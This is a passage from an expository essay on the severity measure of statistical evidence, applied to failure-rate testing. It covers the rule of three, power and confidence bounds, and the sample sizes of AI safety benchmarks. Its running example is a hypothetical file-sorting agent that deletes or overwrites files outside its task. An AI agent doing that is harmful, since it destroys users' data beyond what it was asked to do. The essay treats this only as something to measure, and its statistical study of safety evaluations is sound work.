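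Spanos does use "at most" for the births, which is harmless there because the probability of exactly 5,152 boys is tiny. In the same calculation, Spanos also replaces the binomial probabilities with a normal curve, and allows this for any test with 40 or more trials. The approximation works for a rate near one half but can be badly wrong for rare failures. With one failure in 100 trials, it would give "above 0.1%" a severity of 0.998, based on a p-value of 0.002 instead of the exact 0.095. Software calculates the exact binomial figures instantly, so there is no reason to approximate.

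In the temperature example, the severities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, so 0.84 for "above 151" means 0.16 for "at most 151". With counts, ties make the sum less than 1. One failure in 1,000 trials gives "above 0.1%" a severity of 0.37 and "at most 0.1%" a severity of 0.26. The missing 0.37 is the probability of exactly one failure when the rate is 0.1%. Both severities are low, so the trials have tested neither claim well. Mayo and Spanos warned in 2006 that low severity for a claim does not imply high severity for its denial.

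### The same p-value from more trials

Spanos (2023), in *Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem*, traces the worry about very large samples to Joseph Berkson, who observed in 1938 that p-values tend to be small when samples are large. Berkson wrote that a test whose result one knows in advance "is no test at all", and that with some 200,000 observations, one of the standard tests would reject the null hypothesis almost regardless of the data.

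The problem is milder for a promise of the form "at most 0.1%". If the true rate is below 0.1%, more trials make a rejection less likely. But if the true rate is 0.11%, a test with ten million trials will almost certainly reject the promise with a tiny p-value, even though few customers would care about the difference. A reader who sees only the p-value might think the true rate is far above 0.1%.

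The next table holds the p-value roughly constant, at just under 0.05, and changes the number of trials.

| Result | Observed rate | Severity of "above 0.1%" | Severity of "above 0.15%" | Severity of "above 0.2%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 50 | 2% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 16 failures in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 118 failures in 100,000 | 0.118% | 0.96 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |

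All three results are about equally good evidence that the rate is above 0.1%, but they differ greatly in how far above 0.1% they indicate it is. A long test can detect a small excess, so a result that only just reaches the threshold indicates only a small excess. Mayo and Spanos (2011), in *Error Statistics*, show the same pattern for the mean of a measurement. With a result exactly at the threshold, the severity of the same claim falls from 0.895 with 50 observations to 0.115 with 1,000. They compare the test to a fishing net. If the mesh is fine enough to catch one-inch guppies, catching a fish is poor evidence that the fish is nine inches long. Many researchers mistakenly read the same p-value as stronger evidence when the sample is larger.

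Older remedies adjusted the threshold or the p-value for sample size. In 1958 Erich Lehmann proposed lowering the threshold as the number of observations grows. In 1982 I. J. Good suggested multiplying the p-value by √(n/100), up to a maximum of 0.5. For 16 failures in 10,000 trials, Good's rule turns a p-value of 0.049 into 0.49, which leaves almost no evidence against the promise. Spanos calls such rules ad hoc, and this case supports his criticism. There is fairly good evidence that the rate is above 0.1% and almost none that it is above 0.2%, and a single adjusted number cannot show both.

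This problem arises only if the p-value stays fixed as the number of trials grows, which means that the observed rate must be falling towards the promised one. If the observed rate holds steady, more trials strengthen the evidence. For example, four failures in 1,000 trials give the claim that the failure rate is above 0.3% a severity of 0.65, and 40 in 10,000 give it 0.95.

### Deciding whether a claim is refuted, and by how much

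The calculation fits into a short procedure:

1. Before testing, write down the promised rate p0, the number of trials, what counts as a failure and the severity required.
2. Count the failures, k, and calculate Pr(K < k; p0). In a spreadsheet this is the cumulative binomial function at k − 1. If the answer reaches the required severity, the trials are evidence against the promise. If it falls short, they have not refuted the promise, but that alone is no evidence that the promise is true.
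3. Repeat the calculation for higher rates until the severity drops below the required level. The last rate to pass shows how large an excess the trials support.
4. Report a claim that does not pass as well, such as "above the observed rate".
5. Run a fresh set of trials before calling the promise refuted.

No formula gives the required severity. Mayo and Spanos prefer to report several benchmarks without fixing a level. Spanos raises the level with the number of trials, using 0.7 for 20 trials and 0.9 for about 10,000. A level of 0.7 seems too low for refuting a promise, because one failure in 350 trials would then count as a refutation, even though a system exactly as good as promised would fail at least once in that many trials about 30% of the time.

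The cost of mistakes is a better reason to change the level. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026) uses the example of a factory that checks its devices to show that the cut-off with the lowest cost allows more false alarms as missed faults become more expensive. Calculating that cut-off requires knowing what share of the devices are faulty, which nobody knows for a new system. Still, a company for which one lost file costs far more than an unnecessary investigation could reasonably investigate at 0.8, provided it chose that level beforehand and does not describe the result as a refutation.

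Suppose the company with the file-sorting agent requires a severity of 0.95 and runs 2,000 tasks. In seven of them, the agent deletes or overwrites a file outside the task. The claim that the failure rate is above 0.1% passes with a severity of 0.995, which is strong evidence against the promise of 1 in 1,000. "Above 0.16%" passes with 0.96, but "above 0.17%" falls just short of 0.95. "Above 0.35%", the observed rate, has a severity of only 0.45. The company then runs 2,000 new tasks and sees six failures, which by themselves give "above 0.1%" a severity of 0.98. If the trials were sound, the company can now tell the manufacturer that the promise is false. It has good evidence of a rate above roughly 1 in 600, but it should not claim that the agent ruins a file more than once in every 300 tasks.

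## Calculating severity when no failure is seen, or very few

If the manufacturer corrects its agent, the new version will need its own test. Few or no failures in that test can be good evidence that the rate is now low, but a test can fail to refute a promised rate without supporting it. For example, if the true rate were 0.2%, the earlier 1,000-trial test would still fail to reject "at most 0.1%" 86% of the time.

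### What Neyman asked of a test that fails to reject

Neyman's warning against treating an unrejected hypothesis as confirmed comes from a 1955 reply to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to measure how far evidence confirms a hypothesis. Mayo's *Neyman, Power, and Severity* (2014) quotes the passage. Carnap's example had so few observations that the chance of detecting a real departure from the hypothesis was "extremely slim", so Neyman thought it would be "dangerous" to feel confident.

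Two years later, Neyman (1957) criticized Fisher in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*. In a textbook example, Fisher had tested whether the ratio of black-eyed to red-eyed members was the same across 33 families of *Gammarus*, a small crustacean. The p-value was about 0.3, and he concluded that "effectively all the families agree". Neyman called this "much too automatic", because a large p-value can occur even when the hypothesis is badly wrong. He wanted to know how much it would matter if the families differed by some stated amount, and how probable a large p-value would then be. If it would be quite probable, Neyman would report only that the experiment was too small, or too poorly designed, to settle the question.

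Neyman's *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956) gives a farming example of what can go wrong. Fisher had invented a type of field trial that tests several treatments at once, such as nitrogen and phosphate fertilisers. Early users repeated each combination only two or three times, or not at all, and then checked whether the effect of one fertiliser depended on the other. If they found nothing significant, they went on as if there were no dependence, although one of them, Frank Yates, had written that it is rarely negligible. Neyman had shown in 1935 that with three repetitions, this practice could produce misleading results far more often than the significance level suggested.

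Fisher objected that the test hypothesis alone is not enough to calculate the probability of missing an error. Neyman agreed, and said this is why a tester must also specify the alternatives. For a failure rate, that means naming a higher rate that would matter. Many tests of practical size could distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.1%, but almost none could do so for 0.11% and 0.1%.

Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist Statistics as a Theory of Inductive Inference*, turn Neyman's advice into a principle of evidence, which is the strong form of severe testing. A p-value that is not small is evidence that a given discrepancy is absent only if the test would very probably have produced a smaller p-value had the discrepancy been present. Mayo and Cox admit that this principle is more controversial than the corresponding one for small p-values.

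### Ms Rosy's mistake

Mayo and Spanos illustrate the principle with a character called Ms Rosy. The test hypothesis is that the mean of some quantity, such as the level of lead in people's blood, is at most 12. Single readings have a standard deviation of 2, so the mean of 100 readings has a standard error of 0.2. The testers will reject the hypothesis if the mean reading is above 12.4. The mean reading is 12.3, so they do not reject it, and Ms Rosy infers that the true mean is at most 12.1.

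If the true mean were 12.1, the testers would get a mean reading above 12.3 only 16% of the time, so the claim "at most 12.1" passes with a severity of 0.16. The other 84% of the time, the result would look more reassuring than the one observed. The observed reading is better evidence against the claim than for it, because the opposite claim, "above 12.1", passes with a severity of 0.84.

The same reading does support weaker claims. The claim that the mean is at most 12.63 passes with a severity of 0.95, and the claim that it is at most 13 passes with 0.9997. Whether this is reassuring depends on how dangerous a level of 12.63 would be. Ms Rosy could have made a sound claim by asking how high the mean could be before a reading as low as 12.3 became very improbable.

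### The rule for a clean test

For a claim that a failure rate is low, the results that agree less well are those with more failures. If a tester sees k failures in n trials, then

SEV(p < p1) = Pr(K > k; p1).

A rate of exactly p1 is the worst case here too, because any higher rate would make more failures even more probable. The claim "at most p1" has the same severity.

A clean test is one in which the tester recorded no failure. Then k is 0, and the severity is the probability of at least one failure. At a rate of p1, each trial goes well with probability 1 − p1, so all n go well with probability (1 − p1)^n. This gives

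SEV(p < p1) = 1 − (1 − p1)^n.

Suppose an AI model completes 520 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no failures would be 0.99^520, or about 0.005, so the claim that the rate is below 1% passes with a severity of 0.995. If the rate were 0.1%, the probability would be 0.999^520, or about 0.59, so the claim that the rate is below 0.1% passes with a severity of only 0.41.

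A test with no failures gives no support to any claim that the rate is *above* some value. The severity of every such claim is zero, because no result has fewer failures than none. An upper limit from such a test is therefore no sign that the rate is high. If 30 trials without a failure leave open a rate of 9%, the test was too limited to rule that rate out, but it gave no evidence that the rate is near 9%.

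### The rule of three

One can also run the calculation backwards, to find the lowest limit that a clean test supports at a chosen severity. For a severity of 0.95, the probability of a clean test must be 0.05, so (1 − p1)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p1) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When p1 is small, ln(1 − p1) is very close to −p1, and so

p1 ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For 520 clean trials it gives 0.577%, while the exact answer is 0.574%, or about 1 in 174. The approximation is worse for very short tests, giving 30% instead of 26% for 10 clean trials. The rules for severities of 0.90 and 0.99 are 2.3/n and 4.6/n. Software that reports a two-sided 95% interval will usually give about 3.7/n for a clean test, because it splits the 5% error evenly between the two sides.

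Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it for samples of more than 30 patients. They want surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. After 100 operations without a disaster, a surgeon can rule out a disaster rate above about 3%, but 3% may be far more than patients would accept. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also require the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials.

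Some Bayesians think such limits are too cautious to be useful. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using 95% limits to be conservative can backfire when people use them in later calculations. It recommends starting from a prior probability distribution that includes everything already known about the event. This is a fair point for decisions, because a company that sees no failures in 520 trials and budgets for a failure rate of 0.57% will probably set aside too much money.

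The disagreement is entirely about the prior, though. After a clean test, a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior over all rates will give "below p1" a probability of 1 − (1 − p1)^(n + 1), which is almost identical to the severity. A Bayesian who based the prior on earlier models, as with the engineer's pump, would get a different answer because the calculation would combine those models' record with the new result.

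### How many trials a claim needs

Solving the clean-test formula for n gives the number of trials needed to reach a severity of s:

n = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p1), rounded up.

The last column of this table gives the number needed for the claim to still pass with a severity of 0.95 after one failure.

| Claim | Severity 0.90, clean | Severity 0.95, clean | Severity 0.99, clean | Severity 0.95, one failure |
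|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| Below 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

The number of trials needed depends more on how low the claimed failure rate is than on how strong the evidence must be. Raising the severity from 0.90 to 0.99 doubles the number of trials, while claiming a rate ten times lower multiplies it by ten.

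### One failure can leave a limit standing

A test with one failure can still be evidence of a low rate, but the limit that passes with a severity of 0.95 rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. The limit is about 6.3/n with two failures and about 7.8/n with three.

The next table compares a test of 520 trials that produced no failures with one that produced a single failure. For "above" claims, severity is Pr(K < k; p1), the rule for failures seen.

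| Rate p1 | No failures: "below p1" | One failure: "below p1" | One failure: "above p1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.005 |
| 0.5% | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.005 | below 0.001 | 0.995 |

One failure in 520 is still good evidence that the rate is below 1%, since a system with a rate of 1% would fail more than once in about 97% of such tests. But if the manufacturer had promised a rate of at most 0.1%, the same result would neither refute nor support the promise, and the tester should say so. Although the observed rate is almost twice the promised one, "above 0.1%" has a severity of only 0.59, because a system with a rate of exactly 0.1% would fail at least once in 41% of such tests. "At most 0.1%" has a severity of only 0.10.

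In the tests described in Anthropic's 2023 model card for the language model Claude 2, four of 328 prompts led to a response that was worse than a standard refusal. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The claims that the rate is above 0.33% and that it is below 3.09% each pass with severity 0.975. Four failures therefore support a useful lower bound as well as an upper one, whereas a test with no failures could support only an upper bound.

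### What present safety suites can test

AI developers use test results like these to decide whether a model is ready for release. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". A sound eval needs enough trials to support the claim, which is easy to check. Kaur checks this for eight widely used suites, which are fixed collections of test questions or prompts.

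The main measure in Kaur's audit is the probability of false certification, which is the probability that a model with a given rate of harmful output will produce none in the whole suite. One minus this probability is the severity with which a clean result passes the claim that the model's rate is below the given one. For a rate of 0.1%, the probability of false certification is 73.1% for StrongREJECT (313 prompts), 59.4% for AdvBench (520 prompts) and 12.2% for the largest suite, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. A clean result would therefore give the claim "below 0.1%" a severity of 0.27 on StrongREJECT, 0.41 on AdvBench and 0.88 on SafetyBench.

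For a failure rate of 1%, keeping the chance of false certification below 5% takes only 299 prompts. Seven of the eight suites have at least that many, while XSTest has 250.

The 59.4% is how often a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass AdvBench. It is not the share of passing models that are unsafe, because that share depends on how many models are unsafe to begin with, which the formula does not include.

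Kaur states the assumptions behind these numbers. Only the number of prompts comes from the suites. The harm rates are assumed and are the same for every suite, and the formula treats the prompts as independent trials, although many suites contain groups of similar prompts. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a perfect score on either would not directly put an upper bound on the rate of harmful output. No number of prompts can make up for a scoring method that misses failures. The figures are therefore best read as what each suite's size would allow if these problems were absent.

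Even so, seeing no failures on several hundred independent prompts is a severe test of the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and current models often have failure rates of about that size or higher. In November 2026 results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one security company's safety tests, a single attempt to get around the safeguards against helping with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A few hundred prompts are enough to tell rates like these from much lower ones.

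None of the eight suites could test "below 0.1%" with a severity of 0.95, and a clean run on the largest would give "below 0.01%" a severity of only 0.19. Even a small suite can easily refute a developer's claim that harmful output is extremely rare, though it can hardly support one. In the table above, one failure in 520 trials gives "above 0.001%" a severity of 0.995, while a clean test gives "below 0.001%" a severity of just 0.005. Kaur reaches a similar conclusion using likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the result is under two rival rates.

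Comparing two models takes more trials than setting a limit for one. If the old model has a harm rate of 1% and the new one has half that, a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have a power of 0.8 to detect the improvement, according to Kaur. AdvBench has a power of 0.226. A developer who concludes that two models are equally safe because AdvBench shows no significant difference between them is making the mistake that Neyman saw in Fisher's analysis of crustacean data.

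For very rare harms, bigger suites stop being practical. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run. If the model passed on all of them, the upper limit on the failure rate at a severity of 0.95 would be about 1 in 33,000. That would not be very reassuring if the harm was a catastrophe and the model answered millions of requests a day. For such cases, Kaur advises evaluators to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

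*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that testing only a few responses to each prompt may give "a false sense of security", and proposes importance sampling to learn more from each sample. This method draws responses from a source that produces harmful ones more often, then weights each response to correct for the difference. The estimate can still be too low if the model fails in ways that this source rarely produces.

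Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, take a different approach that relies on a language model assigning a probability to every possible response. They search for harmful responses to a given prompt and add up the probabilities of those they find. The true probability of harm for that prompt is at least this sum, so the method could refute a claim that harm is extremely rare even when ordinary sampling finds no harmful response. It cannot show that the probability is low, because the search may have missed most of the harmful responses.

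### Planning a test and reporting a clean result

Suppose the company wants to test whether the corrected agent loses files in at most 0.1% of tasks, and requires a severity of 0.95. According to the table of test sizes, the agent must complete 2,995 tasks without a failure. Even if its true rate is 0.02%, one-fifth of the 0.1% limit, it has about a 45% chance of losing at least one file and so failing the test.

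With 4,742 tasks, the claim would still pass with a severity of 0.95 if the agent failed once. The same agent would fail at most once about 75% of the time. The longer test costs more, but the company is less likely to end up without an answer about a good agent. It has to choose the number of tasks before it starts, because running extra tasks after seeing a failure changes the error probabilities.

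If the company can run only 2,000 tasks, it should change the claim to one that a test of that size can support. If no task fails, "at most 0.1%" has a severity of 0.86, and "at most 0.15%" has a severity of 0.95. The company can decide before testing whether 0.15% would be good enough, or whether the test is worth running at all.

Seeing no failures may also be unrealistic. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller, with a target of 1,250 patients. By the rule of three, finding no liver problems among them would have put an upper limit of 2.4 per 1,000 on the rate. But the researchers expected about 16 patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group who did not receive it. An office where staff often delete files by mistake would need a similar comparison, or a reliable way to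 tell which losses the agent caused.

After the test, the company should report more than "no failures observed". It should give the number of tasks and failures, how it defined both, and the severity of several claims, including at least one that the test does not support. For example, it might write, "The agent lost no files in 2,995 tasks. The severity is 0.95 for the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, 0.78 for at most 0.05%, and 0.26 for at most 0.01%." A reader who needs a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 can then see that this test is not enough.

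The limit is an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding such limits together makes the total too pessimistic. Suppose the company checked the same 2,995 tasks for ten kinds of failure and found none. Adding ten limits of 0.1% would suggest that up to 1% of tasks could go wrong. But the company can instead count a task as a failure if any of the ten things happened. It would still have no failures in 2,995 tasks, so "at most 0.1% of tasks go wrong in any of these ways" passes with a severity of 0.95.

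Most published results lack the numbers needed for even the simplest of these calculations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks report any statistics. In a preliminary review of nine documents in which AI developers describe their models, Kaur found only one rate of harmful output reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

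## What severity adds to significance thresholds, power and confidence intervals

Few papers report severity. Papers that include statistics usually report whether a result is "significant", and some add the power of the test or a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in at least 95% of repetitions.

Suppose a company tests its agent on 1,000 tasks to check the promised failure rate of at most 0.1%, and the agent loses files in two of them. At a significance threshold of 0.05, the company would reject the promise only if the agent failed on four or more tasks. The table shows four ways of reporting this result, alongside the same reports for a test with no failures.

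| Report | 2 failures in 1,000 | No failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict at the 0.05 threshold | Not significant | Not significant |
| Power against a rate of 0.5% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Two-sided 95% confidence interval | 0.02% to 0.72% | 0% to 0.37% |
| Severity of "below 0.5%" | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Severity of "below 0.2%" | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Severity of "at most 0.1%" | 0.08 | 0.63 |

Although two failures are a worse result than none, the verdict and the power are the same in both columns, and only the confidence interval and the severities differ.

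### What a verdict leaves out

Any count from zero to three failures is "not significant", but the severity of the claim that the rate is below 0.5% falls from 0.99 with no failures to 0.74 with three. Four or more failures are "significant", but the severity of the claim that the rate is above 0.3% rises from 0.65 with four failures to 0.996 with nine. Three and four failures get opposite verdicts, although the severity of the claim that the rate is above 0.1% rises only from 0.92 to 0.98.

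Reporting the p-value restores some of this information. Mayo points out that Lehmann, the main expositor of Neyman and Pearson's theory, told testers to report it routinely. But the p-value concerns only the promised rate. Two failures give a p-value of 0.26, which is little help to a customer who would accept a rate of 0.5% and wants to know whether the test rules out higher rates.

### Power describes the test, not the result

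Power depends on the cut-off and not on the observed result, so it is the same for every non-significant result. Mayo and Spanos show how much this can matter with the blood-lead test that misled Ms Rosy, which rejects "the mean is at most 12" if 100 readings average more than about 12.4. Suppose a true mean of 12.2 would be high enough to matter. The test's power against 12.2 is only 0.169, so by Neyman's standard no non-significant result from it is good evidence that the mean is below 12.2.

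Suppose the readings average 11.8. If the true mean were 12.2, they would average more than 11.8 about 98% of the time, so the claim "at most 12.2" passes with a severity of 0.977. The severity falls to 0.69 if the readings average 12.1, to 0.31 at 12.3 and to 0.17 at 12.39. At 12.39, just below the cut-off for rejection, the severity almost equals the power. Power therefore gives the severity in the worst case, when the test only just fails to reject. A tester who uses power to interpret a much lower average will understate the evidence that the mean is at most 12.2.

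With counts, severity exactly equals power when the result is the largest count that isn't significant. For example, if a test needs four failures in 1,000 for significance, three failures give the claim that the rate is below 0.5% a severity of 0.74, which is also the test's power against a rate of 0.5%.

Four failures are just enough to reject the promise, and they give the claim "above 0.5%" a severity of 0.26, which is one minus the test's power against a rate of 0.5%. The more power a test has against a rate, the weaker the evidence from a narrow rejection that the true rate is above it. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*, the statistician Art Owen writes that nobody should think a rejection shows that the true value is above one the test has high power against, and that he has never met anyone who does. But a reader who knows only the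 verdict and the power cannot tell whether there were four failures or nine, and nine would give "above 0.5%" a severity of 0.93.

Calculating power at the observed rate doesn't solve the problem. For two failures in 1,000, the power against 0.2% is 0.14. This is still how often the test would cross its cut-off, and it will be low after almost any non-significant result. Power is the right thing to calculate when planning a test, because there is no result yet.

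### Confidence bounds give the same numbers

Confidence bounds do depend on the result, and their arithmetic is the same as severity's. A tester who sees k failures finds the exact 95% upper bound, U, by solving

Pr(K ≤ k; U) = 0.05.

If U is the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after k failures, the probability of more than k failures at a rate of U is 0.95. This is the severity with which "the rate is below U" passes. For two failures in 1,000, U is 0.63%. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.036%, and "the rate is above 0.036%" also passes with a severity of 0.95. If the bounds come from a two-sided 95% interval instead, each claim passes with a severity of 0.975.

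Repeating this at every confidence level gives the severity of every claim that the rate is above or below some value.

In these simple models, severity and confidence bounds never conflict if their levels match. The 95% upper bound is at most 0.7% exactly when the claim "below 0.7%" has a severity of at least 0.95. It is therefore fair to ask whether severity just relabels confidence bounds. Owen sees no advantage in severity over a confidence interval, and says its defenders would have to explain why anyone should prefer severity when the two differ about a value.

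Mayo answers that a confidence interval doesn't distinguish between the values inside it, while severity is calculated separately for a claim about each one. In an example from Mayo and Spanos, the blood-lead readings average 12.4, and the two-sided 95% interval runs from 12 to 12.8. The value 12.5 lies inside the interval, but the claim that the true mean is above 12.5 has a severity of only 0.31. The psychologist Brian Haig, who supports Mayo, makes the same argument in *Many perspectives*. Andrew Gelman replies there that people don't have to sort values into those inside and outside the interval, because they can use it simply to show how uncertain an estimate is.

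Gelman is right that a careful reader can interpret a confidence interval correctly. If 12.5 is inside the interval, the data have not ruled it out, but that is no reason to think the mean is above 12.5. A researcher who reports bounds at several confidence levels, as Owen suggests, has in effect reported several severities, so the complaint that severity relabels existing quantities is correct about the numbers.

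Severity differs in being assessed for a specific claim that somebody wants to make. After two failures in 1,000, the confidence interval includes both the manufacturer's promised 0.1% and a critic's 0.7%, but this is little evidence for either side. The test supports neither claim, because "at most 0.1%" has a severity of 0.08 and "above 0.7%" has a severity of 0.007.

Making several claims from one result can raise the error rate, but only modestly. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, object that if someone tests at the full 5% level, gets a non-significant result and then assesses further claims, they no longer control the error rate of the whole exercise. Cella and Martin call Mayo's approach greedy. Further claims in the same direction add no risk, because if "below 0.63%" is true, so is "below 1%".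 The extra risk comes from making claims in both directions. A tester who reports every "above" and every "below" claim with a severity of at least 0.95 could make a false claim in up to 10% of tests. Requiring a severity of at least 0.975 lowers that maximum to 5%, the same as for a two-sided 95% interval.

### The normal value again

Van Dongen and colleagues complained that severity takes no account of the normal water temperature. Their complaint applies equally to confidence intervals. A mean reading of 152 with a standard error of 1 gives a 95% interval from 150 to 154, whether the water is normally at 150 degrees or at 100.

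In her 2025 reply, Mayo uses this interval to argue that if a comparison with 100 degrees were enough to support "above 153", the same reasoning would let one infer a mean as high as 154, which also fits the reading far better than 100 does. She also cites a principle from David Cox and David Hinkley that rules out procedures that would mislead most of the time under some possible value of the unknown quantity. Inferring "above 153" from readings of 152 or more would mislead most of the time if the true mean were exactly 153.

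The normal temperature in the critics' example changes only the urgency. The critics are surely right that the plant needs countermeasures if water that should be at 100 degrees averages 152 and an emergency begins at 153. But the plant does not need evidence of 153 degrees to act. The claim "above 150" passes with a severity of 0.98, and water at 150 is already 50 degrees too hot and only three degrees short of an emergency.

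The critics have a point about reporting. An operator who is told only that the claim "above 153" has a severity of 0.16 might relax, even though the claim "at most 153" has a severity of only 0.84. A good report therefore gives both figures.

### Does severity converge as the sample grows?

A larger sample should bring the tester closer to the truth. In *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* (2026), the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that power has this property and severity does not. If the hypothesis tested is "the mean is at most μ0" and the true mean is a higher value, μ1, the power against μ1 approaches 1 as the sample grows. This happens because the cut-off, measured in standard errors, stays fixed while the likely results move further above it.

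Severity is calculated from the observed result instead of a fixed cut-off, and that result tends to be higher when the true mean is higher. Glymour shows that if the true mean is exactly μ1, the severity of "the mean is above μ1" is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, however large the sample. If the tester requires a severity of 0.95, the claim will then pass 5% of the time, whether there are a hundred observations or a million. Glymour proposes raising the required severity towards 1 as the sample grows.

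The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the true mean is exactly μ1, the boundary of the claim. No reply seems to have appeared in print, but the other cases take only a line of algebra. If the true mean is μ, the severity of "above μ1" is

Φ(Z + √n × (μ − μ1)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n the number of observations and σ the standard deviation of a single one. Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution and represents the luck of the sample. When μ equals μ1, only luck remains, as Glymour found. If μ is above μ1, the second term grows without limit and the severity approaches 1. If μ is below μ1, the severity approaches 0. With enough data, then, severity separates true claims from false ones, except when the truth lies exactly on the boundary.

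Failure counts behave in the same way. This table gives the probability that "below 0.2%" passes with a severity of at least 0.95.

| True failure rate | 1,000 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.79 | above 0.999 |
| 0.2% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.3% | 0 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Power has the same exception. If the true mean is exactly μ0, a test with a 5% significance level rejects 5% of the time at any sample size. Glymour's contrast comes from comparing power when the mean differs from μ0 with severity when the mean is exactly μ1. The 5% is not a defect, since "above μ1" is false when the mean equals μ1, and the tester chose to accept a 5% error rate.

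An agent that fails in exactly 0.2% of tasks will still hardly ever pass a test of "at most 0.2%", even though the claim is true. An agent with a failure rate of 0.19% would need about 1.2 million tasks for an 80% chance of passing. Requiring higher severity would lower the first agent's chance of passing and increase the number of tasks the second needs.

Yanofsky has found a different convergence problem, which arises in tests that may stop early after interim looks at the data. In some of these designs, there is a real chance that severity never converges to the true value, even as the information grows without bound. The algebra above assumes a fixed number of trials, so it does not address this problem.

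### Small tests and exaggerated effects

A small test usually reaches significance only if the observed effect is large, so its significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect, a problem known as the winner's curse. Rochefort-Maranda (2017), in *Inflated Effect Sizes and Underpowered Tests*, argues that the winner's curse makes severity an inadequate measure of evidence. In the paper's simulation, two groups of ten observations have true means that differ by 0.01 and a standard deviation of 6 within each group. The observed difference was 4.25, with a p-value of 0.036. The claim that the true difference is above 0.1 passed with a severity of 0.961, although 0.1 is ten times the true difference.

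Spanos (2022) replies in *Severity and Trustworthy Evidence* that the same analysis does not support the inflated figure, since the claim "above 4.25" has a severity of only 0.5. Spanos also reran the simulation to show how fragile the result was. One more observation per group raised the p-value to 0.067, and eight more raised it to 0.53. With ten observations per group but five other random seeds, the p-values ranged from 0.13 to 0.84.

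This doesn't quite meet the objection that a false claim passed with high severity. A better answer is that this is bound to happen occasionally. A severity of 0.961 means that a true difference of 0.1 or less would produce a result this large at most about 4% of the time, and this simulation was one of those times. *Do "underpowered" tests "exaggerate" population effects?* (2022), a post on Mayo's blog, recommends using a lower confidence bound as the estimate instead of the observed effect. Here the 95% bound is 0.4, which is still much too high but less than a tenth of the observed difference.

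The same can happen with a failure rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.2% and a tester runs ten trials. A single failure is enough to reject the promised 0.1%, so any test that rejects it will show an observed rate at least 50 times the true one. With one failure, the claim "above 0.5%" passes with a severity of 0.95, even though it is false. Only about 2% of ten-trial tests on this system would produce any failure at all. The serious danger is selective publication, because if many companies run the test and only those that see a failure publish, every published claim of "above 0.5%" will be wrong. The severity formula cannot reveal this, because it assumes that the reported test was not selected for its result.

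Mayo and Spanos can consistently recommend larger samples while denying that a significant result from a more powerful test is better evidence, though Rochefort-Maranda (2023) argues otherwise in *Sampling error*. Before a test, planning more trials is better because it makes a real excess more likely to show up and a large excess less likely to occur by chance. Once the results are in, the same p-value from more trials indicates a smaller excess.

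### When a threshold is enough

A threshold works well when someone must decide yes or no on a single claim and has chosen the claim and the size of the test beforehand. An example is the plan to run the corrected agent on 4,742 tasks and accept it if it fails at most once. Any acceptance gives "at most 0.1%" a severity of at least 0.95, so a buyer who cares only about that limit needs only the verdict. Setting the rule in advance also keeps the company from retreating to a weaker claim after seeing the failures. A list of severities does not prevent this, because some claim will always pass.

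It is a mistake to treat a test's opposite verdict as equally informative. If the agent fails twice in 4,742 tasks, the company should not accept the agent. But the claim that the failure rate is above 0.1% then has a severity of only 0.05, so the company has no grounds for telling the manufacturer that its promise is false. In the 1,000-task test, a rejection is good evidence against the promise, but after a non-rejection the severity of the claim that the rate is at most 0.1% can be as low as 0.02.

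A verdict is also not enough for anyone who needs to know how high the failure rate is, or whose limit differs from the one tested. They need the numbers of failures and trials to calculate how severely the data test the claim that matters to them.

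## Checking selection, retries and stopping rules

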